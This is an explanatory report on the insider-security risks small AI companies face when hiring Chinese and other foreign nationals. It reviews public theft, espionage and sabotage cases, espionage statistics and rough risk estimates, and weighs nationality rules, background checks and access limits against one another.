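# Hiring Chinese and other foreign nationals at small AI companies: security risk, staffing costs, vetting and insider controls

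## The decision a small AI company faces

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies in the United States rely heavily on engineers from other countries, and people from China are one of the largest groups among them. These companies also own technology that foreign governments and commercial rivals want. Each company therefore has to decide whom to hire for jobs with access to this technology, and how much access to give each person once hired. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have security departments for this work. At a small AI company, which in this report means one with up to about 100 people and few or no full-time security staff, a founder usually has to do it.

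Whether AI companies should hire foreign nationals became a public dispute in October 2026, after the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI accused of planting a recording device in its headquarters. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*, reported that some technology leaders see the industry's foreign workforce as a national security risk. Others want to recruit more foreign workers. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team had called in April for a faster route to citizenship for such workers, and described foreign hires as a "national strategic asset". Both sides can be right, because a company can lose its best work through an employee and can also fail by turning away the people who would have built its product.

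### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an insider as any person who has, or once had, authorized access to an organization's resources or knowledge of them. This includes employees, contractors, vendors, repair staff and people who have left, as well as someone who never uses the company's servers but knows its prices and strategy. For an AI company, the most useful part of the "insider threat" concept is the risk that someone with legitimate access to its systems or premises uses that access to steal, leak or sabotage.

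CISA's list of insider threats includes foreign espionage, but also employees who want revenge for a missed promotion, steal files in the hope of helping their careers, or accidentally send a sensitive document to the wrong address. A founder who considers only the risk from Chinese nationals overlooks most of these threats.

Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) distinguished spies who pose as employees from employees whose authoritarian home countries pressure them into spying. A check at hiring may catch a false identity, but it cannot catch pressure that begins two years later. Anthropic warned investors about both risks before its stock market listing in November 2026, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The company wrote that people had sought jobs there under false identities, and that state-backed actors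 and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Georgetown University researcher Andrew Lohn told a congressional commission that Chinese recruitment mixes inducements, such as the Thousand Talents program, with coercion (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026).

### What there is to take

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it, which is why researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organization in 2024. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, which is too much to memorize but fits on a pocket-sized drive. An engineer who has permission to copy the file needs no further skill to take it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December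 2025. This is mildly reassuring, but the list would not include thefts that companies never noticed.

Many small companies do not train a model from scratch. They start from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and train it further for a particular job. Lohn notes that even major US companies use Chinese models this way because they can run them on their own servers. A thief gains nothing by taking the original weights from such a company. The valuable parts are the retrained weights, the data the company used to retrain them, and its knowledge of what worked.

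That knowledge is harder to guard than files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Some insights are large, such as a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code, while others are tuning tricks that one person can explain to another in a few sentences.

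The RAND study found no strong correlation between an idea's value and the amount of information needed to convey it. Its example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The study drew on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts, so its findings are informed judgments, not measurements. It also notes that some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks before someone else finds the same thing. A small company should probably ask which of its secrets will still be secret next year.

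Source code falls in between. No one can memorize it all, but a good engineer who has worked on a system for a year can often rebuild its main ideas elsewhere, and it is not always easy to separate the employer's trade secrets from the engineer's own skill. The code itself is trivial to copy. Engineers at many firms download all of it onto a laptop in their first week to do their jobs, so the first step of a theft can look exactly like ordinary work.

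As with model weights, a thief has to copy customer data, because a person can remember only a few records. The theft harms the customers as well as the company. Business plans can be taken without copying anything, because one person can easily remember the price in a coming bid, the date of the next release and the name of the client who is about to leave.

Stolen AI code can also be easier to exploit than secrets stolen from older industries. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that a rival can put AI code to use quickly, whereas stolen chip designs still require someone to build the hardware. Large models need a lot of computing power to run, so this applies most to code, methods and small models, which are mostly what a small company has.

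### Citizenship, residence and permission to work

A *foreign national* is anyone who is not a citizen of the country where the company operates, whatever their immigration status. This includes *permanent residents*, who have the right to live and work in the country indefinitely (in the United States, green card holders). An engineer from Shanghai who has lived in California for fifteen years on a green card is a foreign national until they become a US citizen.

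*Foreign person* is a narrower term from US export law that excludes permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign person* (2024) gives this definition for arms exports. For commercial technology, *Deemed Exports FAQs*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, says the same groups are exempt but uses "foreign national" throughout. Boston College's staff guide *Key Definitions* notes that people often use the two terms as synonyms. A founder who does so may wrongly conclude that the export rules restrict an engineer with a green card. The narrower category also doesn't show who is trustworthy. Alfozan had a green card, according to Dwoskin and colleagues.

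The statuses that a small employer is most likely to meet are these:

| Status | Whom the person may work for | How long it usually lasts | Foreign person under export law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green card (permanent residence) | Any employer | Indefinitely | No |
| Asylum or refugee status | Any employer | Indefinitely in most cases | No |
| H-1B visa, for jobs that need a specialized degree | The employer that petitioned for it; a new employer must file its own petition | Up to six years, longer while a green card application is under way | Yes |
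| Student work permission (Optional Practical Training) | Employers in the graduate's field of study | One year after the degree, with two more for many science and engineering graduates | Yes |

Many engineers move from a student visa to an H-1B and then a green card. The government limits how many green cards go each year to people born in any one country, so applicants from China often wait for years, and an engineer may still be on an H-1B after a decade of blameless work in the United States. An employer can therefore learn almost nothing about loyalty from a person's visa, which reflects their place in a queue. The visa does show how much the person has to lose, because an H-1B engineer who loses a job has only a short time to find another sponsor or leave the country.

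### How a small company differs from a frontier lab

The labs have been spending heavily on counterintelligence. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for this work in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and that OpenAI hired 22. Most such jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. Anthropic's hires in that one year outnumber the entire staff of many start-ups. A 30-person company that hired even one of these specialists would be committing a thirtieth of its headcount to the role and competing with the labs for scarce candidates.

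Wealthy companies can also afford to restrict access to parts of their offices. Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that at Meta even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. A small company often has one room and one code repository. Everybody can read everything, partly because nobody has had time to restrict access, and partly because five people who fix each other's bugs all day need to see each other's code.

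Small companies also tend to give security little attention. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official who has advised smaller firms on these risks, told Axios in 2024 that some of them "just haven't thought about it at all". He thought this was especially true of companies whose investors were pressing for a quick launch. This is one lawyer's impression, but there is little direct evidence about small firms, and most of what follows comes from large ones. Large firms were not always careful either. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), some OpenAI staff had raised concerns about its security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

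Being small does have advantages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that the risk of a leak generally rises with the number of people who work with a secret. Even if all twenty engineers at a small company have access to everything, they may be fewer than the people with access to a single well-guarded project at a large lab. A small company may also be a less tempting target. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that the labs face threats from nation-states that no single company can address alone. Several of these authors work for firms that sell AI security, but the claim is plausible, and if it holds for Anthropic, then a company of thirty cannot stop a determined intelligence service by itself. It can realistically aim to make theft harder for opportunists and to detect it sooner.

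Small AI companies depend more on each employee than frontier labs do, and this difference matters most for hiring. When a frontier lab loses an engineer, it has others who know the system. At a small company, one person may be the only one who understands how the training code works, and two resignations in the same month can delay a release or end the business. A frontier lab can also wrongly reject a few good applicants without much harm, but a small company that has taken four months to find a suitable candidate often can't.

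### When screening became public

In June 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Google and OpenAI had begun screening staff and applicants more closely because they feared that foreign governments were using compromised workers to reach companies' data and intellectual property. PYMNTS's summary, *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, attributed the story to unnamed people who worked directly with the companies. The same sources said that venture capital firms, including Sequoia, had encouraged some of the start-ups they fund to vet more. This matters more to a small company than the changes at Google and OpenAI, since an investor's request is difficult to ignore. The closer screening followed the March 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets.

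Some companies had turned to Strider, a commercial tool that gathers information on possible attempts by foreign intelligence services to recruit scientists. Márquez explains in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Is Reigniting an Old Concern* that when a candidate's name appears in the tool, the employer can look further into their family and financial ties. Márquez adds that checks that go too far may break the law.

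The pressure has since grown and spread to smaller firms. In July 2025 SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relayed a further report of stricter information controls and staff vetting at OpenAI. In April 2026 two US senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, wrote to nine companies asking how many Chinese nationals they employed and how many of those had access to model weights. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) lists the recipients, which include Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as two start-ups, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab.

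### A company of thirty and its three options

Suppose a company has 30 employees, including 20 engineers. It trains its own models and sells businesses access to them. Six of the engineers are Chinese nationals: two have green cards, three are on H-1B visas, and one, a recent graduate, has student work authorization. Under export law, only the four without green cards are foreign persons. This report uses the same example to test each policy.

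Carlin advised AI developers to start by listing their proprietary data and who has access to it. At this company the list takes five minutes to write, because every engineer, including the graduate who started in the summer, can read all the code and copy the weights.

The founders could stop hiring Chinese nationals, or all foreign nationals, and perhaps move the six they now employ off sensitive work or out of the company. Employment law may forbid much of this. Even where the law allows it, the policy would remove up to 30 percent of the engineers and leave the other 14 with the same access as before.

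They could instead hire the best applicant each time and give everyone full access to the systems. The company does this now, and it is the default if nobody makes a decision. It costs nothing until something goes wrong, but it means any one of twenty people could take everything.

The founders could also hire from anywhere and limit access. They would then have to choose whether to set the limits by nationality or by job. If they set them by job, and only four engineers need to copy weights, the other sixteen lose that ability whatever their nationality. These limits protect things a thief has to copy, such as weights and customer records. They protect training methods much less well, because engineers have to know a method to improve it. To keep those methods secret, the founders still depend on whom they hired and whether those people have reason to stay.

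## What insiders at AI companies have done

Few insider cases at AI companies have become public, and almost all of them come from large companies. Large companies have the logs to notice a theft and the lawyers to pursue it, so thefts from small companies probably go unreported more often. Among the known insiders, one engineer wanted to start his own company, others were changing jobs, and an intern seems to have had a grudge. Some applicants used false identities.

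An employer could have tried to stop them with a rule against certain nationalities, a background check at hiring or a limit on access. On the evidence of the known cases, those measures would have worked roughly like this:

| Route | Nationality rule | Background check at hiring | Access limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal ambition | Yes, by refusing every applicant from that country | No | In part |
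| Move to a rival | No | No | In part |
| State recruitment | For some recruits | Unlikely | In part |
| Coercion (no public case at an AI company) | For some targets | Unlikely | In part |
| False identity | No | Only if it confirms who the applicant is | Mostly |
| Grievance | No | Unlikely | Mostly |

### Personal ambition: Linwei Ding

The fullest public record concerns Linwei Ding, the Google engineer indicted shortly before screening tightened in 2024. Ding, a Chinese national, joined the company in May 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he stole information about the hardware and software that let Google's data centers train large AI models. Some of it described chips Google had designed to gain an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to rely less on Nvidia. He began three years after joining,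 while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him.

According to the trial evidence described in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and then founded his own company as chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

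According to the indictment, Google's security staff first questioned Ding in December 2023, about nineteen months after his first upload, because he had uploaded more files while in China. He said he had wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google found the earlier uploads only after learning that he had presented himself as the head of a start-up at an investors' conference in Beijing. Its office records had shown him at work in California on days when he was in China.

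The Justice Department announced the former Google engineer's arrest in March 2024, and a jury convicted him on January 29, 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that prosecutors had not proved this and threw out the espionage counts. He upheld the trade-secret counts, each of which carries up to ten years in prison. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Accounts that give only the January verdict, such as IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), therefore give a stronger impression of spying than the case now supports.

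The court had scheduled Ding's sentencing for September 1. By October he was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. That month the US government sanctioned his company, along with the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities connected to it.

Late in 2023, Ding sought state support by applying to a talent program that Shanghai's city government sponsors. He wrote that he planned to help China build internationally competitive computing power. Founders often tell funders that a project serves the funder's goals, so this is weak evidence that anyone in government directed him. The motive that best fits the record is that he wanted to run a company without starting from nothing.

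A rule against hiring Chinese nationals would have kept Ding out of Google, but it would also have excluded every Chinese engineer who stole nothing. A background check in 2019 would not have found his start-up or the company that tried to recruit him, because he had no ties to either until 2022. Narrower access might have reduced how much he took, though he needed some of the material for his work. An alert on large uploads to personal accounts would have helped most, since it could have exposed him within weeks. Google, with all its security staff, took nineteen months to notice a theft described as "feeble", and a small company that keeps no record of what leaves its network might never notice one.

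### A move to a rival

In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its chatbot, Grok. In its complaint, xAI alleges that Li sold about $7 million of xAI shares, accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files to a personal system a few days before resigning. xAI says it found the copying about two and a half weeks later, when it reviewed its security logs, and that in a meeting with his lawyer present, Li admitted taking files. A federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

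These are allegations in a civil suit, and they do not establish that OpenAI received or wanted any files. xAI sued OpenAI separately that September, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 a judge dismissed that complaint because xAI had not pointed to misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to revise it.

In an older case, Anthony Levandowski, a French-American engineer, left Google's self-driving car project in 2016 to start a truck company that Uber soon bought. Google accused him of downloading about 14,000 files before he left. About a year after the download, Google got an important clue when a supplier accidentally copied a Google employee on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one file and was sentenced to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned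 him before he served any of it.

A nationality rule doesn't stop employees from taking files to a new employer, because people of every nationality change jobs and the new employer may be a local company. Background checks cover an applicant's past, so they can't show where the person will work next. Limiting access helps somewhat, but early and senior engineers tend to need the widest access. Cutting off access on the day someone resigns is sensible, but it would have been too late in both cases because the copying allegedly happened before then. xAI's logs did allow it to act before Li had settled into the new job, whereas Levandowski had been at Uber for months by the time his former employer acted.

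Managers as well as engineers have been accused of taking documents when they leave. In September 2025 Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, sued a former manager and Mercor, a younger competitor that had hired him. Scale alleged that he had taken more than 100 documents about its customers. Mercor said it had no interest in Scale's secrets and had offered to have the manager destroy the files. Small companies often hire from larger rivals, and a new employee who keeps files from a previous job can expose them to a lawsuit they can't afford.

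### State recruitment

The clearest conviction of a technology company employee for working on behalf of a foreign government is that of Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships in the Middle East for Twitter. In 2022 a federal jury found him guilty on six counts, including acting as a foreign agent without registering. He took bribes to pass users' private information to Saudi officials and the royal family, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*. Some of those users had criticized the kingdom. Abouammo later appealed.

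Abouammo was a US citizen. Prosecutors also charged a Saudi engineer at Twitter, Ali Alzabarah, who left for Saudi Arabia before they could arrest him. If the charges against both men are right, the same government recruited a citizen and a foreigner at the same company, and a ban on foreign nationals would have excluded only Alzabarah. Limiting access to user data would have done more to stop Abouammo. He arranged partnerships with broadcasters and celebrities, and probably had little need for the email addresses and phone numbers of dissidents.

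It is not yet clear whether Abdulrahman Alfozan's case belongs in this section. Alfozan, the Saudi engineer whose arrest set off the dispute over foreign hiring in October 2026, has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government.

His career would have reassured most employers. Kanchwala reports in *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* that he studied at MIT and Berkeley, worked at Meta and joined OpenAI in July 2025. By then he had lived in the United States for more than a decade. Dwoskin and colleagues add that he held a mid-level job and had been a part-time partner in a venture capital fund that aims to expand the Middle East's technology industry.

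ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports on a criminal complaint against Alfozan, an OpenAI employee. According to the complaint, OpenAI found an audio recorder on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. The company said Alfozan had planted it a few days earlier. The room had no camera, but other cameras had filmed him near it about six times that month, though he was not authorized to enter it. He had also repeatedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. OpenAI put a camera in the room, which filmed him coming in and checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI fired him.

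OpenAI said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. According to IANS, prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on his computer and are still investigating what he meant to do with them. It is not yet clear what he may have recorded, or how long any recording had gone on before September 30.

Prosecutors have pointed to his contacts with Saudi Arabia mainly to argue that he might flee. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that they cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the royal family. They also alleged that Saudi authorities had booked one-way flights to Riyadh for him and his family for October 12. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bond, whatever the amount. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, who compared the offer to a blank check, ordered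 him held without bail on October 19.

By November 24 the same judge had changed his mind and released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and an order to stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors asked the next day to return Alfozan to custody, and a court was due to hear the request on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Alfozan's lawyer says prosecutors have acknowledged finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent.

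A consulate offering unlimited bail is unusual, as are the alleged flight bookings. Both are consistent with a government protecting its spy or helping a well-connected citizen in trouble abroad, and there is not yet enough public evidence to tell which.

Suppose the allegation about the recorder is true. A company that refused only Chinese applicants would still have hired Alfozan. A background check might have turned up the Middle Eastern venture fund, but plenty of honest engineers have such ties, and his other references were excellent. OpenAI did not allow him in the room, but nothing physically kept him out. At the example company of thirty, an engineer would probably be included in the meeting and so would not need a recorder.

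### Approaches from outside

Some employees become a risk only because someone seeks them out. According to IANS, an engineer in Google's AI division told *The New York Times* in late 2026 that a woman had approached him at a gym in New York. She claimed to be from a little town in California, not far from his own childhood home, and afterwards proposed that they meet for lunch close to his hotel. He became suspicious and reported her, and Google's security team later told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the newspaper, but no court has tested it and the woman has not been publicly identified.

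One member of the same security team estimated that suspected attempts of this kind had nearly doubled in a year. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, since Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all issued advice to employees about such encounters, and staff who have just heard a warning will report more strangers.

In another case, US authorities charged a Russian with stalking staff of the data-analysis company Palantir, Constantin reports. The case shows that employees can attract unwanted attention merely because of where they work, even if they have not applied for anything or answered anyone. The charge does not establish that he was working for the Russian government.

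The Google engineer grew up at least partly in California. A nationality rule would not have made him a less attractive target for whoever sent the woman, if anyone did, and a background check would have found nothing because he had done nothing wrong. He protected the company by telling someone, and Google had a team that could investigate his report and give him an answer. At a small company he could only have told a founder, who might well have dismissed the report. Access limits still matter because an intelligence service that recruits an employee gets only what that employee can reach.

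### Coercion

No public case shows a foreign government forcing an engineer at an AI company to steal. The concern is based on evidence that some governments pressure people abroad through their families. In 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a campaign to make a former Chinese official living in New Jersey return to China. The campaign included bringing his elderly father from China to deliver a threat. The Chinese government considered the former official a fugitive, so his situation was very different from a machine-learning engineer's, but the same method could work on anyone whose parents are within the state's reach.

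Citizenship is a poor guide to who is vulnerable to pressure through relatives. An American citizen whose parents live in Wuhan may be more vulnerable than a Chinese national whose whole family moved to Vancouver years ago. An employer could ask applicants where their relatives live, but millions of people have relatives in China and will never be pressured, and asking creates legal problems.

A person under threat is a victim as well as a risk, and the company's best hope is that they ask for help before they copy anything. They are less likely to ask if the company already treats its Chinese staff as suspects, or if they expect to lose their job and then their visa for speaking up. This suggests that a blanket rule could make this danger worse among the employees who remain, but the argument rests on common sense, since nobody has measured the effect at AI companies.

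### False identity

Some applicants lie about who they are, and Anthropic told investors that it expects to meet more of them, as Constantin reports.

The best-documented schemes are North Korean. Workers apply for remote technology jobs under borrowed or stolen identities, usually with helpers inside the United States, and send their wages to the regime. In June 2025 the Justice Department said that such workers had found jobs at more than 100 American companies. One was a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, where a person overseas had accessed files that included export-controlled technical data. A month later a court sentenced an Arizona woman, Christina Chapman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping workers get jobs at 309 companies, a scheme that brought in more than $17 million.

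These workers seem to be mainly after money, and one who wants to keep the salary has some reason to do the job without drawing attention. The FBI has also warned that some of them copy company code and threaten to publish it once they are found out. For a start-up whose code is most of its value, that is about as bad as theft by a spy.

In July 2024, KnowBe4, a security training company, disclosed that it had hired a software engineer for an internal AI team who was using a real American's identity. The engineer had gone through four video interviews and reference checks, and the background check came back clean because the identity was real. The new employee's laptop began loading malicious software as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4's security staff noticed and cut the laptop off within about 25 minutes, and the company reported no loss of data. KnowBe4 gives new employees very little access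 at first, which limited what the engineer could have taken.

A rule against foreign nationals would have let this applicant through, since on paper he was American. It might have helped him, by encouraging the company to relax about anyone with the right papers. The ordinary background check failed too, because it investigated the name on the form without confirming that the name was his. Confirming that takes a separate check, which is much easier when a company meets its new engineers in person, but start-ups often hire remotely. Early limits on access did work, though a founder in a hurry may skip them and give a new engineer the whole code repository on the first morning, as the example company does.

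### Grievance and sabotage

An insider can also do damage without taking anything. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern two months earlier for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. According to rumors in China, the interference affected more than 8,000 processors and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance called those figures heavily exaggerated and said its commercial products were unaffected. It then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

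The Chinese press attributed the sabotage to anger over how the company shared out computing resources, and suggested that it went on for weeks before the team traced it. The company has published few details, so the motive and duration remain uncertain. Nobody has suggested that a foreign government or rival was involved.

Sabotage of this kind is hard to recognize because training runs often fail for innocent reasons, and deliberate damage can look like an ordinary bug. Engineers who see poor results will suspect the data, the settings or their own code long before they suspect a colleague. Theft is easier to detect because a thief has to move files somewhere, which leaves a trace that a company can look for.

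A nationality rule could hardly have helped a Chinese company hiring in China. A background check would have shown that the intern was a gifted young researcher. In December 2024, while the lawsuit was under way, the former intern shared a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Limiting access would probably have worked, since an intern rarely needs to be able to change other people's training runs without a second person's approval. At the example company, every engineer can do this.

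## How likely insider theft is, and whether nationality predicts it

The known cases show how insiders steal, but not how often. Calculating a rate requires the number of people in a group who steal each year and the size of the group. Nobody knows the first number, because successful thieves and many of the companies they steal from stay quiet. Researchers instead count the people the government has charged. This count is a poor substitute, but it can show whether a company's yearly risk is closer to one in ten or one in ten thousand.

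### What researchers have counted

A survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) lists 224 publicly reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Among the cases where CSIS could identify the actor and the intent, 46 percent involved hacking, which a hiring policy does little to stop. Chinese military or government employees were directly involved in 49 percent, private Chinese citizens in 41 percent, and non-Chinese people, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited, in the other 10 percent. CSIS describes the list as probably incomplete and "more anecdotal than we would like".

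The CSIS list includes only Chinese espionage, so it can't show whether Chinese nationals steal more often than other people. CSIS nevertheless states that nationality predicts espionage and ethnicity does not. That may be right, but the evidence has to come from data on people of all nationalities.

Alex Nowrasteh's *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Cato Institute, 2021) identifies 1,485 people who spied on American soil from 1990 through 2019. Of these, 184 (12.4 percent) were born in China. In an average year, about 1 in 404,000 Chinese-born people in the country became an identified spy, which is 32 times the rate for people born in the United States (1 in 13.1 million).

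Nowrasteh's population figure for China includes tourists and other visitors as well as residents. Tourists don't work for American employers, so the rate among people in technical jobs is probably well above 1 in 404,000. He also defined spying very broadly. More than half of the people on his list had broken arms export law, and many of them were supplying Mexican drug cartels. Without the arms offenders, the rates fall to 1 in 614,000 and 1 in 25.8 million, and the gap between them widens to a factor of 42.

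China ranks 13th among the birthplaces most overrepresented on the full list, so an employer who refused applicants based on these numbers would have to refuse people from several other countries first. People born in Iran were more than three times as likely to appear on the list as people born in China. Many of the Iranian-born people on the list were there for breaking the US trade embargo.

*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) examined court filings on 276 people charged with stealing trade secrets between 1996 and 2020. Andrew Kim is a lawyer who worked with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organization. Court records rarely give ethnicity, so he inferred it from names, classing 137 as Western and 104 as Chinese. Prosecutors alleged that 46 percent of the defendants stole to benefit someone in China, and 42 percent to benefit an American person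 or business.

Only 31 of the 276 defendants were charged with economic espionage, the more serious offense under the Economic Espionage Act and the charge that failed in Linwei Ding's case. About 25 of the 31 were of Chinese descent, or roughly one a year. Economic espionage is hard to prove, so the true number of state-linked thefts is surely higher. Even so, most defendants in Kim's data were charged with ordinary theft, regardless of who benefited.

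### Two government campaigns

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to concentrate on trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage linked to China. It charged 148 people under the initiative (Yu, 2024, *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*). A database of the cases that *MIT Technology Review* built in 2021 showed that about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. Many of the others were abroad or still awaiting trial, so the lack of a conviction doesn't mean they were innocent. The number of people charged is therefore a poor guide to the number who stole.

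The campaign also drifted from its purpose. Only 19 of the 77 cases in the magazine's database included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. A growing share involved academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications. A court dismissed the charges against the best known of them, MIT professor Gang Chen, in January 2022. Kim found that only 3 percent of Economic Espionage Act cases concerned research institutions, as one would expect, since academics publish most of what they discover.

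A month after the Chen dismissal, Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen ended the initiative. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) defended the motives behind the cases and said that the Chinese government "stands apart" as a threat. But he concluded that grouping cases by country had fostered a belief that prosecutors applied a lower standard when prosecuting people with ties to China. He also warned that losing the trust of the communities the Chinese government targets could damage security.

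The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce Departments set up in February 2023, covered Russia and Iran as well as China. By the end of 2024 it had brought 26 criminal cases, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Enforcement Releases 2024 Year in Review*. Few of the early cases were what an AI company would call insider theft. The Department of Justice's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year* (2024) lists 14 cases, seven concerning goods or technology for Russia and three concerning Iran. Only three charged former employees of American companies with stealing secrets and trying to take them to China. One of these employees had worked on self-driving technology at Apple.

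In December 2026 IANS, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reported that the Trump administration had disbanded the strike force, so a drop in prosecutions from now on will not show that theft has decreased.

### From cases to a rate

Kim's figures imply that prosecutors charged about 85 people with Chinese names between 2009 and September 2020, or about seven a year. Nowrasteh's broader list averages 10.5 Chinese-born people a year from 2004 to 2019. Ten a year is therefore a generous rough estimate of the thefts that are discovered.

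The denominator should be the number of people whose jobs give them something to steal. According to estimates based on census surveys, a little over 250,000 Chinese-born people worked in American science, engineering and computing jobs in 2019. Ten a year out of 250,000 is an annual rate of 1 in 25,000. An employer who defines comparable jobs more narrowly, so that only 50,000 people count, would get a rate of 1 in 5,000.

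Some theft goes undetected, and nobody knows how much. The table shows the chance that at least one of the six Chinese engineers at the example company steals over five years if the true rate of theft is 10 or 100 times the detected rate. If each engineer's yearly chance of stealing is *p*, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰, because six people working for five years make 30 person-years.

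| Assumption | One engineer, one year | Six engineers, one year | Six engineers, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors charge every thief | 1 in 25,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Prosecutors charge one thief in 10 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Prosecutors charge one thief in 100 | 1 in 250 | 2.4% | 11% |

The bottom row would mean that a thousand Chinese-born technical workers steal from their employers every year and 990 of them are never charged, which is hard to believe but not impossible. A little evidence supports something nearer the middle row. CSIS mentions more than 1,200 lawsuits that American companies have brought against Chinese entities over stolen intellectual property, or about 50 a year since 2000. If every one involved an insider, which is very unlikely, the multiplier for known but unprosecuted theft would be about five. Unnoticed theft would be additional.

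The formula assumes that the six engineers act independently and that a job at an AI company is no more tempting to a thief than an average technical job. The second assumption is probably wrong, because most of the 250,000 work on things of little interest to foreign governments. The risk of theft by an AI engineer may be several times the average, which is a better reason to take the lower rows seriously than any belief about how many thieves are never caught.

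The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed thefts of model weights, so there are no cases from which to calculate a rate. The absence of cases still suggests a rough upper limit. Suppose that 50 companies have each had weights worth stealing for four years, which makes 200 company-years. If each company's yearly chance of theft is *p*, the chance of seeing no thefts is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1.5 percent. A rate much above that would be hard to reconcile with the record, provided that every theft becomes public. If only one in ten does, the ceiling rises to about 15 percent a year. The record is therefore compatible with both a negligible risk and a serious one.

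### What pushes the estimate up or down

Known thefts undercount the true number because thieves act in secret and companies that notice a theft have reasons not to report it. A public case can frighten customers and investors, and it can reveal the company's weaknesses to other thieves. A small company may also be unable to spare its founder for months of FBI interviews. These reasons apply whatever the thief's nationality, so they affect estimates of the absolute risk much more than comparisons between groups.

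Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

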